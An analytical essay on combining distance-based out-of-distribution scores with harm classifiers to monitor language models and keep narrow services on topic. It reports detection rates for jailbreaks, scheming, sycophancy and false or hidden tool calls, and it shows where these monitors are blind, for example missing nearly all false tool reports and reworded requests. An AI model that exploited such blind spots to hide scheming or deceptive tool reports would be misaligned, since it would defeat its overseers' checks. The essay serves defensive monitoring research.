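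Theory gives some support for adding distance to the classifier's score. Two papers study a classifier that may decline to answer, either because it is unsure or because the input is unfamiliar. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) shows that the best rule for declining compares the classifier's confidence in its most likely label with a density ratio, which measures how much more probable the input is among familiar data than among unfamiliar data. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) shows that the best score is a linear combination of the classifier's expected error and the inverse of such a ratio. The sum in MOOD has this form but uses different terms. Its first term measures how likely the conversation is to be unsafe, not how likely the classifier is to be wrong, and its second term uses only familiar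 data, with no estimate of what unfamiliar data look like.

Unfamiliarity is evidence of harm only under a further condition. Let $p$ be the classifier's probability that a conversation is harmful, and assume that it is accurate for familiar kinds of conversation. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the conversation is of an unfamiliar kind, and $h$ the share of unfamiliar conversations that are harmful. The overall probability of harm is then

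$$(1-\pi)\,p+\pi h,$$

which exceeds $p$ only if $h$ does. With $p=0.01$ and $\pi=0.9$, the probability of harm is 18 per cent if a fifth of unfamiliar conversations are harmful. If only one in 500 is, the probability drops to 0.3 per cent, and unfamiliarity should count in the conversation's favour. MOOD cannot supply a realistic value of $h$, since Feng and colleagues made seven of its eight unfamiliar sets harmful on purpose.

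### How much distance adds

The table shows the percentage of unsafe conversations each monitor caught when Feng and colleagues built it on Gemma 2 9B, an open nine-billion-parameter model from Google.

| Test set | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| False reports about tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
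| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling replies | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Published average | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average without familiar harm | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The published average includes familiar harm, which every monitor catches about 90% of the time. Without it, all the averages are lower, but the gain from using both detectors rises slightly, from 6.9 to 7.9 points.

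Jailbreaks account for the largest part of the gain. With both detectors, the monitor catches 70.0 per cent of them, up from 46.3, and it improves by 14 points on scheming and 10 on sycophancy. But it flags only 0.6 per cent of conversations with insecure code and 0.7 per cent of those with false reports about tools. It flags 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations, so flagging conversations at random at that rate would catch slightly more of these two harms.

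Loosening the classifier's threshold also catches more harmful conversations. When Feng and colleagues let the classifier flag 2 per cent of familiar safe conversations, its published average rose from 38.8 to 44.1 per cent without any distance score. Adding both detectors therefore helps about as much as doubling the false alarms on familiar text. At a stricter threshold, with 0.5 per cent false alarms, the detectors added only one or two points. Small differences shouldn't count for much, because the paper gives two values, 44.8 and 43.1, for the classifier with Mahalanobis distance at 1 per cent.

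### Why some failures stay hidden

In one MOOD conversation, a user asks the assistant to order a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Any reader would notice, but perplexity averages over all the tokens, and only a few are out of place. Suppose a conversation has 400 tokens and a perplexity of 5. If the model instead gave ten of those tokens a probability of one in a thousand each, perplexity would rise only to 5.7. Sycophancy makes the whole reply slightly odd. If half of the 400 tokens were flattery and the model gave each of them a probability of one in twenty, perplexity would double to 10, even though no single token would be very strange.

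Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, replace the average with a running total. They measure the model's uncertainty about the next token at each position and standardise it against the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer gives the model. If $Z_t$ is the standardised uncertainty at token $t$, the total is

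$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t).$$

Ten tokens in a row with $Z_t=3$ add 30 to the total, whether the prompt has 50 tokens or 5,000. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the method on jailbreaks that end in a machine-generated string, and chose harmless prompts with similar perplexities for comparison. With LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the running total had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.46 for ordinary perplexity. The test was designed to put perplexity at a disadvantage, but it shows that token-level scores contain information that an average discards. The method may still miss a fluent lie about a failed tool call, because such a lie needn't make the model less certain of the next word.

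A different weakness of Mahalanobis distance is that it is not independent of the classifier. Feng and colleagues compute it from the internal activations of their trained harm classifier, and the gain largely depends on this choice. With activations from the original Gemma model, before any safety training, the published average was at best 40.0 per cent, barely above the classifier's own 38.8. Training has shaped the classifier's activations to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones, and the distance measures how far a conversation is from the safe ones. Part of what it detects is therefore probably familiar kinds of harm that the classifier's final score underrates.

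The same arrangement could explain the failures. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger model, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, and so did sycophantic and controlling replies. They point out that a model can collapse distinctions that its training set never required. A classifier whose training never required it to detect whether a tool call succeeded may represent honest and dishonest reports almost identically, and no distance computed from that representation will tell them apart. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* also reports uneven results from model internals. Its detectors, meant to flag anomalies for a supervisor to investigate, discriminated well on only some of the tasks.

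### Larger models and broader training

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more sizes of Gemma and three of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. These are the published averages, in per cent.

| Base model | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis | With both | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5 | 32.9 | 34.8 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
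| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4 | 43.0 | 40.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0 | 38.4 | 38.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0 | 43.6 | 43.5 | 7.5 |

Adding both detectors improved performance by five to eight points in five of the six models. The exception was Gemma 27B, where Mahalanobis distance alone did better than the pair. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained this model poorly, since they used the same settings for every model size. The rule for choosing $\lambda$ may also have contributed, because it gives the combined distance score almost no weight if including even a little perplexity reduces detection of familiar harm.

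Their most striking claim is that adding distance achieves more than using a classifier 20 times as large. With Qwen, the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with both detectors caught 36.7 per cent, while the 32-billion-parameter classifier alone caught 36.0 per cent. This didn't hold with Gemma, where the smallest monitor with both detectors caught 34.8 per cent and a classifier only four and a half times its size caught 38.8 per cent.

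A developer could instead give the classifier more varied examples of harm. Feng and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on the original data plus six of the seven new failures, then measuring detection of the seventh. They conclude that variety helps with some failures but not reliably. But their detection figures for Gemma 9B average 51.8 per cent across the seven held-out failures, compared with 39.2 per cent for the original classifier with both detectors. The broader training also does better with each of the other five base models.

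That average needs some care, because the two tool-call failures are similar and training on one helps with the other. With Gemma 9B, broader training did far better on scheming (81.6 per cent against 51.4) and on both tool-call failures, while the distance scores did better on jailbreaks (70.0 against 61.2) and slightly better on sycophancy and controlling replies. Broader training requires somebody to think of six other kinds of failure and collect examples of them, whereas the distance scores required only safe conversations. A developer could use both.

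### Harmless anomalies

Feng and colleagues accept that a monitor with a distance score will also flag harmless conversations because they are unusual, as theirs did with safe conversations translated into Swahili. They argue that a developer can check such anomalies and add the harmless ones to the reference data, and that some false alarms may be worth accepting to catch a catastrophic failure. Updating the reference data works best for anomalies that recur, and someone must have the time and knowledge to check them.

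In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) distinguished unfamiliar text from harmful text by training one classifier with three labels: acceptable, harmful and unfamiliar. Real examples of unfamiliar text are hard to collect in advance, so they had a language model write them. When the familiar data were online comments and the unfamiliar data were maths problems, the classifier separated them perfectly. It did much worse at detecting new kinds of harm, which is the most important task for a safety monitor. When the familiar data came from one category of harm and the unfamiliar data from other categories in the same collection, a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar texts also accepted 56 per cent of the unfamiliar ones in one test and 66 per cent in another.

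A system can also use a distance score to choose which prompts to send to the classifier. Alshaalan and Rodrigues send a prompt to LLaMA Guard, a harm classifier from Meta, only if their running total passes a threshold. On mostly harmless traffic, this cut calls to the classifier by 17 to 22 per cent without making detection worse. But this method cannot catch anything the classifier would miss, because a prompt has to fail both checks before the system flags it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that malicious requests without a machine-made ending produce much the same uncertainty as harmless ones, so some of these requests could skip the classifier.

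### Using distance to find gaps

Developers can also use distance to decide when to retrain a harm classifier. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measures a prompt's Mahalanobis distance to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe prompt, then uses the smaller of the two. Familiar harmful prompts therefore don't count as unusual, as they could if distance were measured from safe text alone. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the prompt triggers a small update to the classifier. The detector caught 95.5 per cent of prompts from ten types of jailbreak, and the classifier's defence against a new type reached its best level after a median of two updates.

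Every unfamiliar prompt in that test was a jailbreak. If the system treats all flagged prompts as attacks, the classifier will learn from an unusual harmless prompt to block others like it. Even familiar prompts caused more false alarms than the threshold would suggest. Yang and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 per cent of training prompts lay beyond it, but the detector's precision of 96.8 per cent implies that it flagged about 3.5 per cent of familiar prompts it had not trained on.

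In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) have people review the conversations that a distance score flags before the classifier is retrained. Their system runs behind a harm classifier sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. It scores each conversation by its average distance to the ten nearest training examples and groups the most distant ones into clusters. When a cluster reaches 30 conversations, Sangfor's security team decides whether it represents a new harm, a harmless change in how people use the service, or noise. Only confirmed harms lead to retraining, and the new training data include harmless requests on the same subject so that the classifier doesn't learn to block the subject itself. Between April and June 2026, the system updated the classifier successfully for 14 of 15 new threats. The six updates the paper describes in detail took 16 to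 24 hours each.

They also ran AdaptiveGuard on those six threats. Its detector missed two of them, misinformation about territorial sovereignty and misinformation that could lead to physical harm, because their wording wasn't unusual. Ming and colleagues expect a distance based on meaning to do better in such cases, but their main results measure the retrained classifier, not how many new harms the distance score found. They report that, in practice, most new categories of harm are discovered through customer complaints. The minimum of 30 conversations also means that nobody reviews an unprecedented attack that occurs only once.

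## The case for distance where the permitted use is narrow

Adding distance to a harm classifier helps only if enough unfamiliar conversations are harmful, and that share is hard to estimate. An operator whose service has one declared purpose doesn't need this estimate. If a company offers an assistant for tax questions and a user asks it for a poem, the request falls outside the service even if the poem is harmless. On this view, distance from the permitted material is sound evidence of a violation, because any use outside the permitted one is a violation.

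Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give three practical reasons for an operator to want a mathematical guarantee that a system stays on topic. People who use a tax assistant to write poetry for free increase the operator's computing bill. A regulator may require tests that are nearly impossible for a model that will talk about anything. Bad answers also get reported in the news, as when a supermarket's meal planner suggested a recipe that would create chlorine gas. Their main example is a health chatbot that declines to help with tax fraud until the user adds a string of symbols to the request.

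The proposal would forbid only some off-topic output. If a medical chatbot repeats "The sky is blue", the answer is off-topic, but it harms no one and nobody would attack the system to get it. Advice on tax fraud should be forbidden because it is harmful and attackers want it. A love poem is harmless, but an operator may still forbid it because many users would ask for one and the computing costs money.

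### A small model trained only on the domain

The method of Emde and colleagues, called VALID, uses two language models. A large general model $L$ writes the answers. A small "guide" model $G$, which the developer trains from scratch on permitted text alone, supplies a second probability for each answer. When a prompt $x$ arrives, $L$ generates an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens, and the system returns it only if

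$$\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}\;\le\;kN,$$

where the operator chooses $k$. If the answer fails, $L$ tries again, up to $T$ times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

The factor $N$ makes this a limit on the average per token. Suppose $L$ gives each token of two answers a probability of 0.1, while $G$ gives 0.05 to each token of the on-topic answer and 0.01 to each token of the off-topic one. The ratio of $L$ to $G$ per token is 2 for the on-topic answer and 10 for the other, and the base-2 logarithms of these ratios are 1 and about 3.3. A $k$ of 2 therefore accepts the on-topic answer and rejects the other, however long they are.

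$G$ never reads the prompt, so a cleverly written prompt cannot mislead it directly. This is what makes a guarantee possible. Let $M(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the whole system returns $y$. In each round, the rule either rejects $y$, which then contributes nothing, or accepts it, which means that $L(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}G(y)$. Adding up the rounds gives

$$M(y\mid x)\;\le\;T\cdot 2^{kN}\,G(y)$$

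for every possible prompt, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. With $k=2$ and a single try, the probability of a ten-token version of the off-topic answer above is at most $(4\times 0.01)^{10}$, or about $10^{-14}$.

Under this rule, if the system rejects an answer, the attacker has to find a prompt that makes $L$ *less* likely to give that answer. Ordering the model to repeat a forbidden sentence word for word makes the sentence very probable under $L$, which makes rejection more likely.

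### What the guarantee costs

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. With $k$ set to reject 10 per cent of on-topic text, the bound was below $10^{-10}$ for 95 per cent of the off-topic texts in all three domains.

The medical test is the closest to a real service. $L$ was Meta's Llama 3 8B, and $G$ had 184 million parameters and was trained mainly on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a biomedical research collection. The off-topic answers came from the non-medical categories of SQuAD, a general reading-comprehension collection. As a plain topic filter, the rule rejected 99 per cent of the off-topic answers and 1 per cent of the medical ones at the best threshold.

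A tighter bound requires a stricter threshold. Lowering the bound to $10^{-5}$ for every off-topic answer in the test meant rejecting 15 per cent of the medical answers. The next table shows the effect on the PubMedQA benchmark, where a question counts as correct only if $L$ chooses the right option and the rule accepts the written answer.

| Upper limit on the probability of any one off-topic test answer | PubMedQA score, per cent |
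|---|---|
| No limit | 73.4 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 66.7 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 47.7 |

Allowing five tries recovers some of this loss. It roughly halved the share of wrongly rejected answers for $k$ above 2, while the bound rose only fivefold. An operator could avoid rejections by letting $G$ answer the questions itself, but such a small model answers them badly. In a toy task of sorting and shifting characters, a small model trained only on the permitted task got 60 to 67 per cent of sequences right, compared with 91 to 93 per cent for the general model.

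The results were much worse when Emde and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, in medical and related subjects including anatomy, nutrition and virology. The system scored 37.1 per cent even with the limit set to 1, which rules out nothing because no probability is higher, and 14.1 per cent at $10^{-10}$. With a looser rule, it could score 65 per cent. These questions are plainly medical, but $G$ had learned medicine in PubMedQA's phrasing and assigned some of the exam text about as low a probability as the off-topic text. Emde and colleagues expect that training $G$ on exam-style questions would help. The filter has only a sample of texts to work from, which can differ a lot from the purpose the operator declares.

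The guarantee also applies to each answer separately. If each forbidden answer has a probability of at most $10^{-5}$, then 100,000 different wordings of the same tax-fraud advice could have a combined probability of 1. Emde and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the sum over all forbidden answers, since their number grows exponentially with length. They suggest that an operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year should aim for a limit of about $10^{-9}$, but that calculation only works for a particular answer, not for a whole topic.

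### A bound on total harm

A cap on the ratio can limit total harm if the same cap applies to every output. Let $R(y)$ be the probability that a reference source produces output $y$, let $P(y)$ be the probability that the system produces it, and let $h(y)\ge 0$ be the harm it does. If $P(y)\le c\,R(y)$ for every $y$, then

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_P[h]&=\sum_y P(y)\,h(y)\;\le\;\sum_y c\,R(y)\,h(y)\\&=c\;\mathbb{E}_R[h].\end{aligned}$$

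If one output in a million from the reference source is harmful and $c$ is 100, at most one in 10,000 of the system's outputs is harmful, and this bound holds even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful.

The bound keeps harm low only if the reference source rarely produces harmful outputs. If one in 1,000 of the source's outputs is harmful, the same cap allows up to one in ten of the system's outputs to be harmful. The cap must also apply to every possible output, because if even one harmful output were exempt, the system could produce it every time.

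VALID has a cap of this form, but its $c$ is $T\cdot 2^{kN}$, which grows with the length of the answer. At the threshold that best separated medical from off-topic answers ($k=5.35$), $c$ is about $10^{32}$ for a 20-token answer. This is far too large to usefully limit total harm, though the bound on a particular off-topic answer can be tight.

A small fixed $c$ would not work here either, because $G$ doesn't take the question as input. If $G$ gives each token of a good 20-token answer a probability of 0.05, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-26}$. With $c=100$, the system could return that answer at most once in $10^{24}$ tries, even to a user who asked the right question. A reference model that took the question as input could give good answers realistic probabilities, but an attacker could then use the question to manipulate the model.

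The *quantilizer*, a design for an agent that chooses between actions, uses the same inequality. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 paper, announced the year before in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015). Taylor worried that an agent told to maximise some measure of success will do damage that the measure leaves out, as a trading program might cause a market crash while making money. A quantilizer instead takes a trusted distribution, such as the actions people normally take, ranks its actions by the measure, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the trusted distribution, so $c=1/q$.

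*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the idea with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. If the heap holds a million apples and $q$ is 1 per cent, the agent picks at random from the 10,000 that look best. Even if the rotten one is among them, the chance of picking it is one in 10,000.

Two objections to quantilizers also apply to filters. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) questions whether limiting how hard an agent optimises is worthwhile, since the limit would restrict all of the agent's planning and not just the dangerous part. Both objections are weaker for a narrow service, because its operator can collect and read a sample of permitted answers and loses little if the system becomes useless at everything else.

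### Rejecting unsupported requests

An operator who only wants to keep a service on a broad topic may not need such an elaborate method. Ganguly and colleagues report that nearly all methods separated mathematics problems from philosophy, literature and cooking, often with near-perfect AUROC. These included two older detectors whose AUROC on toxic comments and hate speech was only 0.62 to 0.79. A distance score that is poor at recognising abuse can therefore still be good enough to keep a maths tutoring service on topic.

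*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee for people who use the service as intended. It is meant for services such as a shop's assistant for orders and returns, which should turn away a request for medical advice before using computing time on an answer. Its gate scores each request by applying a linear formula to the numbers that represent the request in one layer of a language model. In a timing test, this added about 0.2 milliseconds to a 9.6-millisecond pass through the model. In the main version, the developer fits the formula to examples of both supported and unsupported requests, so it isn't a pure typicality filter.

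The guarantee comes from conformal calibration, which sets the threshold in the usual way, so that about a share $\varepsilon$ of $M$ held-out supported requests score above it. If a new supported request comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $M+1$ scores, and so

$$\Pr(\text{the gate rejects a supported request})\;\le\;\varepsilon+\frac{1}{M+1}.$$

With 999 held-out requests and $\varepsilon$ at 5 per cent, the limit is 5.1 per cent. The limit holds however bad the score is, because even a useless score gives new requests random ranks. It therefore doesn't limit how many unsupported requests get through. VALID, by contrast, gives a guarantee about forbidden answers but none about wrongly rejected ones.

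Li and colleagues also keep a running score of the evidence that the traffic as a whole has drifted out of scope. The score starts at 1, and with their settings each rejection multiplies it by about 6 and each acceptance by about 0.74. If the gate rejects requests no more often than the calibrated limit, the score has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100, even if the operator checks it after every request. Starting from 1, three rejections in a row take it past 100. The score could alert an operator to a sudden rise in misuse, but it doesn't identify the requests responsible.

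The next table shows the percentage of requests that each of three versions of the gate rejected, with $\varepsilon$ at 5 per cent. The trained gate uses the linear formula, and the other two use distance from supported requests.

| Permitted use | What arrived | Trained gate | Mahalanobis | Near neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Sentences from a German–English translation collection | 100 | 100 | 98 |
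| Travel requests | Banking requests | 94 | 92 | 67 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from a logical-inference test | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 38 types of banking request | 39 other types of banking request | 4 | 18 | 9 |
| 38 types of banking request | Supported requests in new words | 13 | 100 | 73 |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Distance works well when the topics are far apart, such as travel and banking. But on the newsgroup test, Mahalanobis distance rejected nothing despite an AUROC of 0.84.

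The two banking rows count against the idea that distance measures whether a request is within the declared use. For the second row, Li and colleagues had a language model reword 500 supported requests without changing what the customer wanted. The Mahalanobis gate rejected all 500, but accepted 82 per cent of the requests for things the service did not offer. The 5 per cent guarantee does not apply here, because the reworded requests don't come from the same source as the calibration requests. Li and colleagues treat the result as a question of how an operator defines the boundary of the service, but a bank is unlikely to define its service by how customers phrase their questions.

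The trained gate was more tolerant of rewording but missed nearly all the unsupported banking requests. In a separate comparison on the same banking collection, it reached an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.671 for Mahalanobis distance. Examples of unsupported requests can evidently help a lot, though I would not rely on the 0.958 figure for a new service.

### Harm inside the topic

Tax fraud is off-topic for the health chatbot but on-topic for a tax assistant, and advice on hiding income uses much the same vocabulary as advice on declaring it. Emde and colleagues concede that $G$ will often fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so their method can "shush" a model but probably not align it. $G$ also scores an answer without its question, so the system might accept "Once a year", a sensible reply to someone who asks when a tax report is due, as a reply to someone who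 asks how often to shower.

The supermarket's meal planner shows the same problem, since a meal planner should produce recipes. VALID's rule averages over tokens, as perplexity does, so in a long recipe the few words that name the chemicals may barely affect the result.

Some off-topic messages should still get an answer. If a user tells a tax assistant that debt has left them thinking about suicide, a stock refusal is a terrible reply. An operator can send such messages to a person or a different system, but needs something other than distance to identify them.

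The argument weakens as the permitted use widens. The operator of a general assistant allows poems, tax questions and chemistry homework, and forbids little except harm. "Outside the declared use" then means roughly the same as "harmful", so the declaration no longer gives a reason to treat distance as a violation. A reference set broad enough for such a service is also harder to keep free of harmful text, which raises the reference's own harm in the ratio bound and makes the choice of texts open to dispute. Coding assistants fall in between, because their purpose is easy to state but programmers write software about almost everything, including poetry, tax and computer viruses.

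## The case that unusual and harmful are different properties

For a general assistant, a distance score is useful only as evidence of harm, and sceptics think it is weak evidence. A question about medieval heraldry is unusual but harmless, while a stalker's request for help finding someone's new address can read like an ordinary request. To learn how often unusual texts are harmful, a developer has to look at harmful texts, and a typicality filter is trained without them.

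### The best test compares two probabilities

Let $p_{\text{safe}}(x)$ be the probability of a text $x$ among safe texts, and $p_{\text{harm}}(x)$ its probability among harmful ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, identifies the best test for telling the two groups apart. Among all tests with the same false alarm rate, the one with the fewest misses flags a text when the *likelihood ratio*

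$$LR(x)=\frac{p_{\text{harm}}(x)}{p_{\text{safe}}(x)}$$

is above a threshold. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, add that ranking inputs by this ratio gives the highest possible AUROC.

A distance score uses only the denominator of the ratio, the density of ordinary text. Mahalanobis distance ranks texts exactly as the density of a single bell-shaped distribution would, and Diers and Pigorsch describe distance to the nearest neighbours as an indirect estimate of local density. Bishop pointed out in 1994 that flagging low density amounts to using the ratio with a constant numerator, which means the filter works as if harmful text were spread evenly over the whole space.

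Suppose that there are only three types of text: everyday requests (A), questions about heraldry (B) and questions about computer security (C).

| Type | Share of safe texts | Share of harmful texts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.4999 | 5.05 |

A typicality filter flags B first because B is the rarest type among safe texts, yet B texts are the least likely of the three to be harmful. If one text in ten is harmful overall, then 1 per cent of B texts are harmful, compared with 6 per cent of A texts and 36 per cent of C texts.

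With a single rare type, the mistake has little overall effect, and the AUROC is 0.70 whether the filter ranks by rarity or by the ratio. The mistake matters more at a strict threshold. If the operator accepts flagging one safe text in 1,000, the typicality filter flags only heraldry and catches 0.01 per cent of harmful texts. Flagging about one C text in 99 at random would flag the same number of safe texts and catch 0.5 per cent of harmful ones. Real traffic also contains many rare subjects. With 50 types like B, each taking its share from A, the filter would flag 5 per cent of safe texts and only 0.5 per cent of harmful ones before it reached C.

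Distance can be the best score even when harmful texts aren't evenly spread. It ranks texts as well as the ratio does whenever the ratio keeps rising as safe texts become rarer. If safe texts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful texts follow one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2, distance from the mean is the best possible score, with an AUROC of 0.70. If the harmful texts instead have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same score has an AUROC of 0.30, which is worse than guessing. Zhang and Wischik use a case like the second to explain why an image model can assign higher probability to images of house numbers than to its own training images. In a safety filter, the second case would mean that harmful texts are blander than ordinary ones, and a careful attacker would try to write such texts. A sample of safe texts can't show which case applies,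 because safe texts have the same distribution in both.

The ratio is a standard that no real filter reaches, because nobody has a representative sample of all harmful text. A harm classifier tries to estimate it. If a share $\alpha$ of texts is harmful, the probability that a given text is harmful is

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\,LR(x)}},$$

which rises with the ratio. A classifier trained on labelled examples therefore aims at the right quantity, but its estimate may be poor for harms unlike those examples. Li and colleagues ran into this problem with images. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

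Other methods put a stand-in for the missing distribution in the numerator. Zhang and Wischik show that several apparently unrelated fixes for image detectors do this, including one that uses a file compressor to represent images in general. VALID, the domain filter of Emde and colleagues, similarly uses a large general model as the stand-in. This works if the stand-in resembles what the operator wants to catch. A general language model is a reasonable stand-in for off-topic text but a poor one for harmful text, because it would also have to distinguish most harmful text from harmless conversation on every other subject.

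### The same gap in network security

Security researchers had this argument before chatbots existed. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few network operators used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite extensive research on them. Most systems in use searched for known attacks. The anomaly detectors relied on Dorothy Denning's 1987 assumption that malicious activity has characteristics that normal use lacks.

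Sommer and Paxson describe a "semantic gap" between a detector's output and what the operator needs. The detector flags abnormal activity, and the operator has to work out whether it is an attack. Network traffic varies so much that new but harmless activity appears constantly, and an analyst has to spend time on each case. Local rules also matter, since one organisation may forbid file-sharing that another allows.

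In the "closed world" of the title, anything unlike the known examples must belong to the opposite class. Sommer and Paxson argue that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble its training examples than at finding meaningful outliers. They think spam filters work well because developers can train them on plenty of examples of both spam and legitimate mail.

"Outside the Closed World", a 2010 paper on network intrusion detection, advises researchers to choose a narrow task for anomaly detection, specify the attacks they want to find, and explain why those attacks would show up in the chosen measurements, rather than abandon the method. A filter for a tax assistant can follow this advice more easily than one for a general chatbot. Text reviewers also have an advantage over network analysts because they can usually read a flagged prompt and judge it in seconds, but a system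 that blocks prompts automatically loses this advantage.

### Distance can miss a different source altogether

Even a perfect OOD detector would only identify texts from an unfamiliar source, and somebody would still have to decide which of them are harmful. Li and colleagues question whether common methods can even identify unfamiliar sources. They tested detectors for image classifiers that measure how far the classifier's internal features for an image are from those for its training images.

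In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks until it classified about 95 per cent correctly. They then used Mahalanobis distance to detect photographs of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above guessing, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The network had learned to distinguish cats from vehicles, and nothing in its training required it to separate them from dogs.

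Li and colleagues measured how much overlap limits detection in larger models, using four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier given labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector has no examples of the unfamiliar ones. On difficult collections, even the oracle couldn't separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but the experiment shows only what a linear classifier can achieve with those features.

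Irrelevant features further reduce detection performance. Suppose an embedding has 1,024 independent dimensions, scaled so that safe texts have a standard deviation of 1 in each, and harmful texts differ from safe ones only by a shift of 4 in one dimension. A filter that used only that dimension would have an AUROC of 0.995. Mahalanobis distance over all the dimensions would have an AUROC of about 0.60, because random variation in the other 1,023 masks the shift.

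Li and colleagues found this effect in the ImageNet networks. When they kept only the combinations of features that best separated each unfamiliar collection, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. They needed the unfamiliar images to choose the combinations, so a developer who has only safe text can't do the same. A choice that suited one collection also worsened detection of two others.

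How much of this applies to text depends on where the embeddings come from. The cat and dog experiment is directly relevant to the monitors of Feng and colleagues, which measure distance in the activations of a trained harm classifier. Such overlap could explain why the monitors miss false reports about tools. General text encoders, such as the three in T3, are less prone to this problem because their developers train them to represent many differences in meaning, not just a few labels.

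Broader training doesn't fully remove the problem, at least with images. DINOv2, the largest network that Li and colleagues tested, learned from internet-scale data without category labels, which makes it the closest equivalent of a modern text encoder. On their hardest ImageNet comparison, the oracle's AUROC with DINOv2's features was still below 0.95. The problem of irrelevant features applies fully to text as well, and may be worse for a general encoder, whose numbers also reflect subject, style and length.

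Another large part of the paper criticises detectors that treat a classifier's uncertainty about its label as a sign of unfamiliarity. This criticism doesn't apply to typicality filters, which don't use labels. This part includes the paper's only test on text, in which Li and colleagues used a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An uncertainty threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar sentence pairs also accepted at least 95 per cent of pairs from a collection based on image captions, and 83 to 88 per cent of pairs from a question-answering collection. The caption collection uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model's confident answers there may be correct.

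Li and colleagues also tested adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to a confidence score, an approach similar to MOOD's weighted sum. The sum helped some networks detect images of textures but had no clear advantage on two other collections. In MOOD, however, the classifier's score measures harm directly, so the two terms are more likely to contribute different information.

### Every score has a blind spot

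Some limits apply to any distance score, however good the features. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no test can beat chance against every possible source of outliers, even if the developer knows the distribution of ordinary data exactly. A score reduces each input to a single number, and many different inputs usually share the same number. A source of outliers can therefore produce the same scores as ordinary data, equally often, from a different mix of inputs. At any threshold, the test then flags the same share of those outliers as of ordinary data.

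Their simplest example is a round cloud of points in the plane. Reflecting every point in the upper-left and lower-right quarters across the horizontal axis moves the whole cloud into the other two quarters. This changes the distribution, but every point stays the same distance from the centre, so a test based on that distance can't detect the change.

The proof shows that a claim to detect "anything unusual" is too broad, and that a developer has to specify which outliers matter. It doesn't show that any particular harm lies in a blind spot.

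Testing for membership of the typical set does not solve the problem. In the earlier coin example, the typical set leaves out the all-heads sequence, although no other sequence is as probable. Zhang and colleagues observe that replacing one of the set's sequences with all-heads would give a set of the same size with slightly more probability, so size and probability alone give no reason to prefer the typical set. Li and colleagues point out that the centre of a high-dimensional bell-shaped cloud looks highly atypical if a test measures distance from the centre, but perfectly typical if it measures the average of the coordinates.

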